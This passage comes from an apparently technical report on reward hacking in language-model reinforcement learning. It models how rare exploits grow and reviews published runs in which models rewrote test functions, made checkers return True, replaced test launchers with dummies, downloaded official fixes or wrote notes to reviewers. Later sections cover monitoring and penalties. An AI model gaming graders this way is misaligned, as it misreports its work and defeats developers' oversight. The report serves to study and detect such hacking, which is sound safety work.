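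The coefficient is never negative, so a failed exploit gets no direct penalty, but exploits can still become rarer. Suppose the model passes 90% of its attempts and an exploit works half the time. The filter discards the exploit more often than other attempts, so its share of attempts is multiplied by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, each round. An exploit's share stays constant when its success rate equals the model's overall success rate, as under GRPO.

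The coefficient also doesn't depend on the other rollouts in the group. If all 16 attempts at a prompt succeed and one is an exploit, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of zero. A filter that keeps every success trains on it with the same weight as the honest solutions. Because the weights are equal, this doesn't change the exploit's share on average, but it gives the model an example to imitate.

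The total number of successes matters much more. In the one-number model, if the software averages the loss over the kept rollouts, the first update is proportional to the exploit's share of them minus its current probability. If one exploit is the only success in a step of 256 rollouts, this difference is almost exactly 1. GRPO with groups of 16 gives 0.015, about 66 times less. If 51 honest solutions also succeed, filtering gives 0.019, about the same as GRPO. The learning rate and Adam change the size of the actual step in both methods, but filtering changes the policy far more abruptly when almost nothing succeeds.

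GRPO also favors exploits on tasks the model can't do, though less abruptly. *Kevin* (2025) describes early runs in which a 7-billion-parameter model had to write fast code for graphics processors and often copied the reference implementation. The developers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which still found other hacks.

Both methods need to sample the behavior at least once, but missing it matters more with filtering. In the running example, GRPO can sample the exploit at any of 200 steps, and a step without it hardly changes its probability. If a developer instead splits the same 51,200 rollouts into three filtering rounds, the first has an 18% chance of containing no exploit. If that happens, fine-tuning trains the model on solutions without the exploit, which may make it even rarer in the second round.

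Sampling at a temperature below 1 can make this worse. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled 32 attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems, which gives 240,000 rollouts per round. At a temperature of 1, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur an expected 24 times per round. If the exploit depends on a single choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.7 makes it 52 times rarer, and the expected number falls to about 0.5.

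### Which method works better on reasoning tasks

The most direct comparison is in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trained two models on mathematics problems with 1,024 prompts and four responses per prompt in each iteration, tuning each method separately. RAFT++ is the paper's variant of RAFT with importance weights and PPO's clipping. Reinforce is a plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

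| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ never trained on failures but finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, slowed around iteration 100, and then fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to entropy, which fell much faster than under GRPO and left the model with fewer kinds of solution to sample. Raising the upper clipping limit to 0.28 kept entropy higher and improved results late in the run.

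The early iterations are therefore the most important for a rare exploit. Filtering would quickly amplify an exploit that appeared then, but one that hadn't yet appeared would probably become harder to sample as entropy fell. At 4,096 rollouts per iteration, an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 should appear about 40 times in the first 100 iterations, so a run of this size would sample it early enough for filtering to amplify it.

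Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, the models answered 41% and 48% of test questions correctly. Expert iteration raised this to 48% and 53%, and the best version of PPO raised it to 46% and 51%. Without supervised fine-tuning, PPO scored one point higher than expert iteration on the same benchmark, but on a simpler one expert iteration scored 58% to PPO's 44% with the smaller model and 69% to 51% with the larger.

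Expert iteration used about ten times as many rollouts as PPO in the first of these comparisons. When Havrilla and colleagues cut the attempts per question from 96 to 4 in the runs without supervised fine-tuning, expert iteration needed about as many rollouts as PPO and lost only a few points of accuracy. A rare exploit would have many more chances to appear with 96 attempts per question than with 4.

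They also measured how often at least one of 96 attempts was correct. Most models of similar size were within three points of the best result on this measure, whichever method was used to train them. They conclude that neither method explored much beyond what the models could already do.

Havrilla and colleagues warn that the comparison may give different results when the reward is unreliable. Expert iteration has no built-in equivalent of PPO's clipping and KL penalty, although a KL penalty of the usual size would barely slow the growth of an exploit that earns a full reward.

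### Exploits that pass the filter

There is less direct evidence about exploits under filtering than about accuracy. The clearest early cases involve correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions with five options, where a guess is right about 20% of the time however bad the reasoning. When they sampled at higher temperatures to collect more successes, they also collected many correct answers with faulty reasoning, and on arithmetic the model's written working degenerated into nonsense. When Singh and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, it produced substantially more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning.

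An exploit can also look like honest work. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied math problems whose prompts contained the answer disguised as a problem ID. The model could use that answer while writing a plausible derivation, and a correctness filter would accept the response. Their method computes the weight change each response would cause, sorts the responses into two clusters, and has a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each to decide which cluster is the exploit. Choosing the fine-tuning examples with this method reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task, bringing the model closer to one trained without the loophole.

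Filtering lets the developer inspect the training examples before any training happens, an advantage that Dong and colleagues emphasize. If an exploit makes up 1% of the kept set, reading 300 kept solutions gives a 95% chance of seeing it. If it appears in 1 in 10,000 unfiltered rollouts, the same chance requires reading about 30,000 of them. Inspection works only if the reader can recognize the exploit, which the disguised answers make difficult.

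The developer can then change the selection rule. *IR³* (2026) proposes selecting the best of N responses by their reward minus an estimate of how much each relies on hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that removing exploits from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning kept hacking below 20% while preserving legitimate performance, but this required a reliable way to identify the exploits.

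When a detector misses some exploits, filtering out the ones it catches can let the others take over. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that when a monitor could recognize only some kinds of hack, models trained with the detected hacks filtered out still hacked, almost exclusively in ways the monitor couldn't detect. The share formula predicts this when honest success is rare. Removing the detected exploits lowers V, the fraction of rollouts that pass, so each undetected exploit makes up a larger share of what remains.

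## Runs in which a rare exploit became dominant, and runs in which none did

The forecasts so far come from formulas scaled to a single Qwen run. To check them against a finished run, we need the exploit's base rate, the number of rollouts per step and the step at which the exploit became dominant. Hardly any published runs include all three.

The table lists runs in which a model could earn reward through an exploit and the researchers tracked whether it did. "Examples" means the model's fine-tuning data contained exploits, and "documents" means the model trained on texts describing them. "Unreported" means the text of the write-up gives no number, though some write-ups show the curve in a graph.

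| Run | Knowledge of the exploit | Base rate | Rollouts per step | Onset | Dominant | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LeetCode problems | none | 0.09%, counting failed attempts | 256 | steps 80–100 | unreported | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, number puzzles | none | unreported | probably 256 | unreported | unreported | 60% (3B) |
| Six other models, number puzzles | none | unreported | probably 256 | never | never | did not learn it |
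| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, number puzzles | examples | near 0 | probably 256 | within 100 steps | within a few hundred steps | 85% (Qwen2.5-7B, at T = 1) |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, number puzzles | examples | near 0 | probably 256 | unreported | never | under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, number puzzles | examples | near 0 | probably 256 | never | never | near 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B and 32B, contest programming | documents | very small | unreported | unreported | unreported | learned it, no figure |
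| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, contest programming | documents | very small | unreported | never | never | did not learn it |
| The same four models, contest programming | prompt | unreported | unreported | unreported | unreported | learned it in most settings |
| GPT-OSS-120B, varied coding tasks | none | unreported | unreported | unreported | unreported | frequent, no single figure |
| Kimi K2.5, varied coding tasks | none | lower than GPT-OSS-120B's | unreported | unreported | unreported | frequent on some tasks, never on one set |

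### One loophole, trained hundreds of times

The 0.09% base rate comes from Qwen3-4B in *Steering RL Training*. The paper trained the model for 200 steps on 992 LeetCode problems, with a reward of 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The model learned to hack in every observed run. On held-out problems, the trained models hacked in 79% of answers. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also wrote their own test function, so about 93% of answers tampered with the tests. The same model trained with the loophole closed hacked in about 0% of answers.

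The researchers say the model discovered the loophole at about 80 to 100 steps, but it must have tried the exploit much earlier. At an attempt rate of 0.09% and 256 rollouts per step, a run should contain about 18 attempts in its first 80 steps even if that rate never rises. But if only a tenth of those attempts succeeded, we would expect only 1.8 successes by step 80, with a 16% chance of none. The 80 to 100 steps could therefore be mostly slow growth from early successes, or partly a wait for the first success, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

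The final hacking rate also depended on the prompt. In a single run, the researchers explained in more detail what the test function should do, so that the model couldn't tamper with it out of confusion. Hacking still appeared within 200 steps but reached only about 21%.

One run is weak evidence about timing, because the first few successes arrive at random times. Deng and colleagues trained 305 runs on the same loophole with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. When they used five runs of a 4-billion-parameter setup to predict the median takeover step of five others, the average error ranged from 9% to 45% across setups, excluding the one with a low learning rate. We used the normalized growth law to estimate about 270 steps for the running example from the 90 steps the Qwen run took. If the 90-step figure is off by 45%, the estimate could be anywhere from 150 to 390 steps, not counting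 any error in the law.

Deng and colleagues also found that hacking became dominant earlier when they raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64. The push formulas predict an effect in this direction.

They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.95, which would usually remove an exploit that depended on a single token with probability 1 in 10,000. The rewritten test function still became dominant, so the model must have reached it through tokens that were each fairly likely in context. For example, it might finish a solution, start adding its own tests, and pick the function name that the prompt has just mentioned.

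### Eight models and a number puzzle

The runs in *Countdown-Code* are the best record of models that did not find an exploit. The model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the function that checks the solution, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore earn the reward by rewriting the check or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

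Of eight models trained with GRPO and no special preparation, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle. Training used 4,000 problems, 5 passes over the data, a batch size of 32 and 8 rollouts per problem. If the batch size counts problems, a run had up to 625 steps of 256 rollouts, or 160,000 rollouts in total. An exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 16 times in that many rollouts.

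In the six failures, the exploit may never have appeared, in which case the rule of three puts its base rate below about 1 in 53,000. It may also have appeared several times but been outcompeted each time by the honest solutions those models were learning to produce. A smoothed curve close to zero is consistent with both explanations, and a count of exploits in the training rollouts would have distinguished them.

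The two models that hacked may not have started with a rare exploit. Qwen2.5-3B always cheated by changing the target. In a published example, it has to reach 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. After trying several sums, the last of which gives 175, its response suggests that the problem may contain an error and sets the target to 175. A weak model might do this when it fails to find a solution, which happens often. The researchers do not give a base rate, but we expect a shortcut like this to appear far more often than a rewrite of the checker, which this model never used.

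The researchers then fine-tuned the models that hadn't hacked on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the check. About 1.2% of them, roughly 187, had passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in 80 to 90% of rollouts at their peaks. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the checker to return True, which o4-mini had sometimes done in the fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuning had supplied this exploit as well as the tendency to cheat.

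The fine-tuned models started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate close to zero. A model that imitated its fine-tuning data exactly would cheat in 1.2% of rollouts. That would look like zero on most graphs, but it is three exploits per step, so there would be no wait for the first one. Going from 1.2% to 50% in 100 steps would require the log-odds to rise by 0.044 per step, a little over half the average speed we inferred for the Qwen3-4B run. So the fast onset is unremarkable if the base rate was anywhere near 1%.

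Rarity doesn't explain why the exploit failed to become dominant in some models. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning, but its exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, while the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. If these models also began near 1.2%, each sampled well over a thousand exploits during its run. The researchers suggest that differences in capacity, architecture and pretraining are responsible, but they don't know the cause.

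A further experiment fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Hacking started earlier when the data contained more exploits. Llama-3.2-3B ended near 80% hacking at all three levels, including the lowest, which had 100 exploits. The same model had stayed below 20% after seeing 187 exploits among 15,600 examples. The share of exploits therefore seems to matter more than the count, as we would expect if fine-tuning sets the base rate by imitation. The two experiments may differ in other ways, such as how well the model had learned the honest task.

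In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-3B ended up hacking in 60% of answers without fine-tuning, but leveled off at about 19% after fine-tuning on data with 5% exploits. The other 95% of the data consisted of correct solutions by a much stronger model. Hacking probably fell because these taught Qwen2.5-3B to solve puzzles it would otherwise have given up on.

### Supplying the exploit through documents and prompts

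Researchers studying reward hacking often can't wait for a model to find an exploit, so they tell the model about it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in a 2025 study of how reward hacking in production coding environments leads to broader misalignment. They described the exploits either in the prompt or in synthetic documents, which are invented articles and posts added to the model's training data late in pretraining. They also tested the effect of diluting these documents with ordinary pretraining text.

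Training on documents about reward hacking slightly raises the base rate of attempts. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on documents that described a fictional Claude that hacks often but contained no demonstrations. The models then solved simple Python tasks whose grading code they could see and overwrite. After light training on answer format, 0.09% of answers tried to overwrite the test function, compared with 0.02% for a baseline model. Only the model trained on these documents succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

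At 0.03%, a run the size of our running example would sample about 15 successful exploits, or one every 13 steps. The baseline model might have sampled none. A change of a few hundredths of a percentage point can therefore determine whether a run has any exploits to reinforce. But after more realistic post-training, the rate of overwriting fell to zero or was indistinguishable from zero.

The UK AI Security Institute reproduced MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment with open models. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom wrote about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three exploits that work on every problem, such as exiting before the tests run, and trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models mentioned the exploits 25 to 30% of the time,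 compared with 0 to 7% for models not trained on the documents. But when they wrote code without hints, they hacked extremely rarely, and the models not trained on the documents never did.

In reinforcement learning with two seeds per model, both Olmo models reliably learned to hack, while both GPT-OSS models did not. The institute gives no numerical base rates, so we can't tell whether the Olmo models hacked more often to begin with or their hacking rates grew faster during training.

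A configuration error at the institute led to extra runs that make the GPT-OSS failure easier to interpret. In these runs, the models that had read the documents also received a system prompt that described the exploits in plain English and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack, including both GPT-OSS models, even though the starting weights and exploits were the same as before. The most likely explanation is that the description made the exploits common enough to sample. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a low base rate can be the only thing keeping a model from learning an exploit.

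Golechha and colleagues at the institute had to adjust their setup before the document-trained models would hack at all. They moved to a much harder set of programming problems and kept only those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5% of the time. They also enlarged the groups and raised the upper clip limit to encourage exploration. Each change should help a rare exploit for the reasons given earlier, but the write-up doesn't isolate the effect of each.

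In several of the institute's runs, a model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more reliably. A developer who stopped one of these runs during the collapse would have counted it as a run without hacking.

Prompts can also change how fast an exploit spreads without mentioning it. Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" under several system prompts. With no system prompt, a 1-billion-parameter model used the word in half of its responses by step 64. With an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colors, the model reached that rate by step 41, probably because naming metals makes "silver" more likely. With an instruction permitting it to optimize for any scoring pattern, it took 51 steps. A 3-billion-parameter model took 66 steps with no system prompt and 53 with the instruction about metals, but did not reach half within 100 steps when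 permitted to optimize for any scoring pattern. Nobody has explained that failure, and with one run per setting it may be chance.

### Finding exploits without help

GPT-OSS-120B, which failed to learn hacking from documents in the institute's runs, learned it without synthetic documents in other runs from 2026. Those runs trained it and Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on a wide range of hackable coding environments, and both models learned to hack. Some environments came from public software-engineering benchmarks, and others were built only to offer many different exploits. The training used a curriculum that ordered the environments to encourage exploration and changed the mix as some became saturated.

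GPT-OSS-120B tried many kinds of exploits. In one environment the tests couldn't be overwritten, so the model replaced the program that launched them with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi K2.5 started with a lower tendency to hack and was harder to train. It never found an exploit on the SWE-Fixer tasks.

The contrast between the two GPT-OSS-120B results shows that knowing the model is little help in predicting the base rate. The institute's environment had three exploits and one kind of task. With dozens of environments and many exploits, a run needs to sample only one exploit for reinforcement to begin, and a strategy learned on an easy environment can carry over to a harder one. The curriculum uses this transfer. But the two experiments also differed in their tools, their training software and probably much else. Variety doesn't guarantee hacking either, since EleutherAI failed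 to elicit much of it from smaller Qwen models with 26 exploits available.

### Exploits that nobody planted

In all the runs above, researchers built the loophole and monitored its use. Exploits in ordinary training runs are harder to study because nobody measures the base rate of a behavior they haven't thought of.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a language model to propose research ideas and used another model to judge them against the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to submit a template with a placeholder where the idea should go. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, counted it as a match, and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, rose sharply, and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11.

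We can estimate the starting rate each growth law would need to produce this curve. We take "near zero" at epoch 6 to mean 1% and "near 1.0" at epoch 11 to mean 99%, and assume that all the reward came from the exploit. We then use those five epochs to set each law's speed and run it backward to the start of training.

| Growth law | Implied rate at the start of training |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 in 360 |
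| Normalized, large groups | 1 in 1,100 |
| Constant growth | 1 in 6 million |

Under constant growth, the exploit would have started out so rare that a run of ordinary size would be unlikely to sample it, let alone reinforce it steadily from the first epoch. Growth must have been slower while the exploit was rare, or must have begun only after the exploit first occurred by chance, well into the run. The other two laws give plausible starting rates. Slower growth at low rates would match the planted-word runs, where the rarest words grew more slowly than the common ones. These conclusions depend on how we read "near zero". If the rate at epoch 6 was 0.1%, the constant-growth law would give faster growth and an even smaller starting rate.

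Large developers now publish accounts of hacking in their own runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, a habit that transferred from environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer to tasks whose prompts did not. It had also learned to add many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also tended to hack, which Anthropic did not detect until late in training.

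In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems, including hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Exploits spread far enough in production to justify losing three days of training. The company gives no base rates or step counts for any of these cases, so we don't know how rare the exploits were at the start.

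In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures from a large run. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents in 147 environments, and made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. In 60 environments, the model could see some form of the reference answer, for instance in the feedback on a failed attempt.

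In one set of software tasks, the agents could recover the official fix from the repository's version history. After the developers removed the history, 24 of 66 sessions in an audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the others and about 0.24 overall. If the training software compares all 66 sessions with one another without normalizing, downloading had an average advantage of +0.34 and everything else −0.19. The developers caught the exploit while it was becoming dominant, at a rate of 36%, which is close to the frequency p at which p(1 − p) is largest and p rises fastest.

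An exploit can spread even when it scores lower than the best honest work. In an environment where agents wrote an interpreter for a low-level programming language, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest program's score. In one audit, 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score.

Zarov and colleagues also caught at least one exploit while it was still rare. An agent building a C compiler ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table. It recognized the programs even after the environment renamed their variables, and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. We don't know how often the policy would have produced this table without a fix. Building the table takes many deliberate steps, so its base rate was probably far lower than a download's.

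### How the runs compare with the estimates

Four cases in this report have enough figures to compare roughly how often the exploit should have appeared at the start of training.

| Run | Expected occurrences per step at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models, number puzzles, if they imitated their data | 3 | took over in two 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, never in Llama-3.1-8B |
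| Qwen3-4B, LeetCode | 0.23 attempts, successes unreported | took off after 80 to 100 steps |
| The word "Tuesday" | 0.2 | 47.7% after 100 steps |
| Average pattern in the unseeded run by Lyu and colleagues | 0.002 | none common after 300 steps |

The rate in the last row is the combined base rate of that run's 14 patterns, about 1 in 9,200, divided by 14. This gives an average of about 1 in 129,000 per pattern, so the average pattern was expected to appear only 0.6 times in the whole run. That is too few to learn anything about how fast a pattern would have grown.

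Our running example expects 0.026 occurrences per step, which is almost exactly midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the rarest exploits that took over and the patterns that didn't. The Qwen3-4B run is the only one in the table that may have tested an exploit at that frequency. If only a tenth of its early attempts succeeded, it started with 0.023 successes per step, nearly the same as the running example, and the exploit still became dominant well within 200 steps. If most attempts succeeded, the run is much weaker evidence about an exploit with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The researchers could measure the success rate of those first attempts from stored rollouts, and knowing it would improve our forecast more than any other figure in this section.

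The comparison also shows that no single number of occurrences per step is a threshold for every run. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with fewer than about 1.9 rewarded occurrences per step became common. "Tuesday" became common with a tenth as many, but it had little competition, while in the mathematics runs several patterns competed with one another and with correct answers. A threshold from a published run may not hold in a run with a different learning rate or different competition.

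### Which runs get published

Researchers who study hacking change the setup until it happens. The researchers behind the Qwen3-4B run dropped the problems that the model already solved every time, and noted that the rest had to be hard enough to induce hacking within a reasonable number of steps. They also tried other loopholes before choosing one that was very rare at the start. The institute switched to harder problems, bigger groups and a higher clip limit after earlier runs hadn't hacked consistently. The record of exploits that became dominant is therefore good evidence that this can happen from a low base rate, but poor evidence of how often it does.

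Failures to produce hacking are published less often, and usually as brief mentions in reports of experiments that succeeded. EleutherAI's account of its Qwen runs is unusual in opening with the failure, though the group then switched to a model family that generalizes hacking more readily. The 325 runs of Deng and colleagues, the largest collection so far, all use loopholes that the team expected to produce hacking, so they show when hacking takes over but not how likely a model is to find a new loophole.

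Developers of production models, by contrast, want the exploit to stop, so they cut its growth short. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, and Zarov and colleagues repaired the environments while the run continued. In the run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge model examined every submission that passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks earned zero reward. An exploit that the judge always recognized would have had nothing to reinforce it. We can't tell from these runs how far the exploit would have gone, so they should not count as runs in which a rare exploit failed to spread.

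Some exploits that did spread are missing too, because nobody recognized them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, which kept the flawed environment in training longer. The company also trained a model on 80 of its production environments that had either been exploited in at least one earlier run or looked exploitable on review. It doesn't say how many were in each group, so we can't work out how often a known loophole in a production environment led to an exploit that anyone noticed.

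## Catching the growth while the behavior is still rare

Developers have usually noticed exploits late. Downloaded fixes, for example, had reached 36% of audited sessions by the time the developers caught them, and a useful warning has to come earlier than that.

### Why average reward hides the early phase

Suppose the model in the running example solves 20% of its attempts honestly. A step of 256 rollouts then contains about 51 successes, and chance moves that number by about 6 from step to step. At its base rate of 1 in 10,000, the exploit adds one success every 49 steps on average. At 1 in 100, after a hundredfold rise, it adds about two per step, still within the noise. Honest accuracy is usually rising too, so even a visible climb in average reward looks like progress.

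Over the same period, exploits rise from 1 every 39 steps to 2.6 per step. A developer could set an alarm for three exploits within ten steps. At the base rate, a ten-step window has a 0.2% chance of setting it off. The chance is 47% at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 99% at 1 in 300.

The table shows how many steps would remain until the exploit is dominant under the growth laws we scaled to the Qwen3-4B run.

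| Exploit's rate at the alarm | Exploits per step | Steps left, plain gradient | Steps left, normalized | Steps left, constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.26 | 81 | 85 | 89 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.6 | 9 | 27 | 59 |
| 1 in 10 | 26 | 1 | 7 | 28 |

The laws give nearly the same result at 1 in 1,000 because the Qwen run started at about that rate. An alarm that triggers when the behavior reaches 1 in 100 samples might leave either 59 steps to react or only 9.

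### What to log

The most useful number to track is how many rollouts per step show the behavior, with failed attempts counted separately. A simple rule is often enough to detect a known exploit. In the LeetCode runs, software can check whether a program defines its own run_tests(). Labeling every rollout is feasible at scale, since Deng and colleagues recorded detected hacks at each step for more than 19 million rollouts.

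To catch exploits nobody has thought of, the developer can save every rollout with an unusually large advantage. In a group of 16, a lone success gets a normalized advantage of 3.87, the highest possible. A step with 16 groups produces at most about six lone successes on average, few enough for a person or a language model to read. This method will nearly always catch an exploit on a prompt that the model otherwise fails. It will usually miss exploits on easy prompts, but training barely reinforces those.

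The size of these advantages also helps predict how fast the behavior grows. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compared all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit for each test passed. With partial credit, the first 50 hacks in a run had a lower average advantage and hacking took over slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant.

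The variance of reward within groups has limited use as an early warning. In the runs by Prime Intellect, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the planted word's takeover, too late to prevent it. Early in training, honest successes and failures supply nearly all the variance, so a rare exploit hardly changes the average. Variance is more useful on a prompt where every earlier group had zero variance, because the first group with any variance contains the model's first success there and is worth reading.

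A developer can also score a sample of rollouts with a stricter grader and track the gap between its scores and the training grader's. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used this gap, together with the share of high-scoring outputs that showed the shortcut, to identify when hacking began in six runs with deliberately biased judges. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478.

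The first 60 steps, before any hacking, gave some indication of the order in which the six runs would begin to hack. For each run, the researchers calculated an odds ratio comparing success at the real task in outputs with and without the shortcut. Hacking began after step 450 in the two runs with the lowest ratios (0.53 and 0.57) and by step 116 in the three with the highest (0.91 to 1.09). A shortcut that tends to accompany good answers gets reinforced along with them. But six runs is a small sample, and the method needs enough early examples of the shortcut. The running example would produce only one or two exploits in 60 steps, which is too few.

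General-purpose detectors are too noisy to count rare exploits. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested off-the-shelf language models on reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets. The chance that a model rated a random hack more suspicious than a random honest transcript ranged from 0.817 to 0.962, and the strongest models did worse on tasks with many tool calls. If the ratings of hacks and honest transcripts follow normal curves of equal width, the best model could catch about 81% of hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of honest rollouts. In the running example, that means 13 false alarms and 0.2 real detections per step when the exploit's rate is 1 in 1,000. If the model flagged only 0.1% of honest rollouts, it would catch about 28% of hacks.

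### Asking the model what it knows

Counting exploits can't give a warning before the model samples one. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier signal in what a model can explain about exploits. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on contest problems, using an incomplete test program open to three exploits, including exiting before the tests run. A complete test program measured real correctness but had no effect on training.

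At saved checkpoints, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of problems with finished solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass while failing the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Using a fixed threshold, they found that signs of these abilities emerged in order.

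| What emerged | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the grader will accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how an exploit works | 103 |
| Hacking in at least 25% of rollouts, sustained | 164 |

The training reward did not reveal the exploit. The share of programs passing the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Reading the model's reasoning would have helped only partly, because about a third of the exploit explanations the model gave when asked directly did not appear there.

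Beigi and colleagues then combined the answers into one score, the fraction of known exploits for which all three answers earned at least 4. This score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. They also sorted 200 checkpoints from before that point by this score and by the current hacking rate. The table shows the hacking rate 20 steps later.

| Current hacking rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
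|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

On average, a checkpoint that rarely hacked but had a high score was closer to trouble than one that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had a low score.

This is less impressive for exploits as rare as ours. The "under 5%" row mixes checkpoints that hack once in 10,000 rollouts with others that hack once in 25. At the average speed we inferred for the Qwen3-4B run, 20 steps would raise a rate of 0.1% to about 0.5% and a rate of 4% to about 16%. The score's predictions may therefore partly reflect differences in the current hack rate, which a simple count would also have shown. The questions also require a set of known exploits, so they can't reveal one nobody has thought of.

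The score measures what the model can explain, so it can stay high after hacking stops. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3% within 80 steps, but the score stayed near 0.73. When they switched back to the incomplete tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Most of that speedup is expected, since growth from 3% skips the slow early phase. But a developer who catches an exploit and repairs the grader still has a model in which the exploit is no longer rare. Blocking only two of the three exploits did little good, because the remaining one reached 49% to 61% of rollouts within 60 steps.

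### How good a detector must be

If a detector flags exploits during training, the software can remove the flagged rollouts from the update or penalize them. How well either option works depends on recall, R, the fraction of exploits that the detector flags.

Removing flagged exploits lowers the rate at which exploits reach the update from p to p(1 − R). If the unflagged exploits are reinforced as strongly as before, every growth time lengthens by a factor of 1/(1 − R). The table applies this to the running example, assuming the exploit stays at its base rate.

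| Recall | Rate of unflagged exploits | Expected in the run | Chance of at least one | Growth slower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 33,000 | 1.5 | 78% | 3.3 times |
| 0.9 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 40% | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 1 in a million | 0.05 | 5% | 100 times |

Removing flagged exploits delays growth but never reverses it, because an unflagged exploit that passes has an advantage of at least zero. The delay may still last longer than the training run, or give honest solutions time to become common. This assumes that the detector misses exploits at random, since a variant that it always misses isn't delayed at all.

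A penalty can reverse the growth. Suppose an unflagged exploit earns 1, a flagged one earns −c, and the average reward on the prompt is V. The exploit becomes rarer if

(1 − R) − cR < V

| Recall | Penalty c needed when nothing else passes (V = 0) | Penalty c needed when V = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | above 0.43 | above 0.14 |
| 0.9 | above 0.11 | none beyond canceling the reward |
| 0.99 | above 0.01 | none beyond canceling the reward |

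Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the condition on hard prompts. If a flagged exploit's reward is even slightly below that of 15 identical failures, its advantage is −3.87, whatever the size of the penalty. An unflagged exploit has an advantage of +3.87, so the average is 3.87 · (1 − 2R), where R is recall. Any penalty that puts flagged exploits below the failures therefore works if recall is above one half, but no penalty works if recall is below one half. A penalty that exactly cancels the reward gives flagged exploits an advantage of zero, so only the unflagged ones affect the update and the behavior keeps growing.

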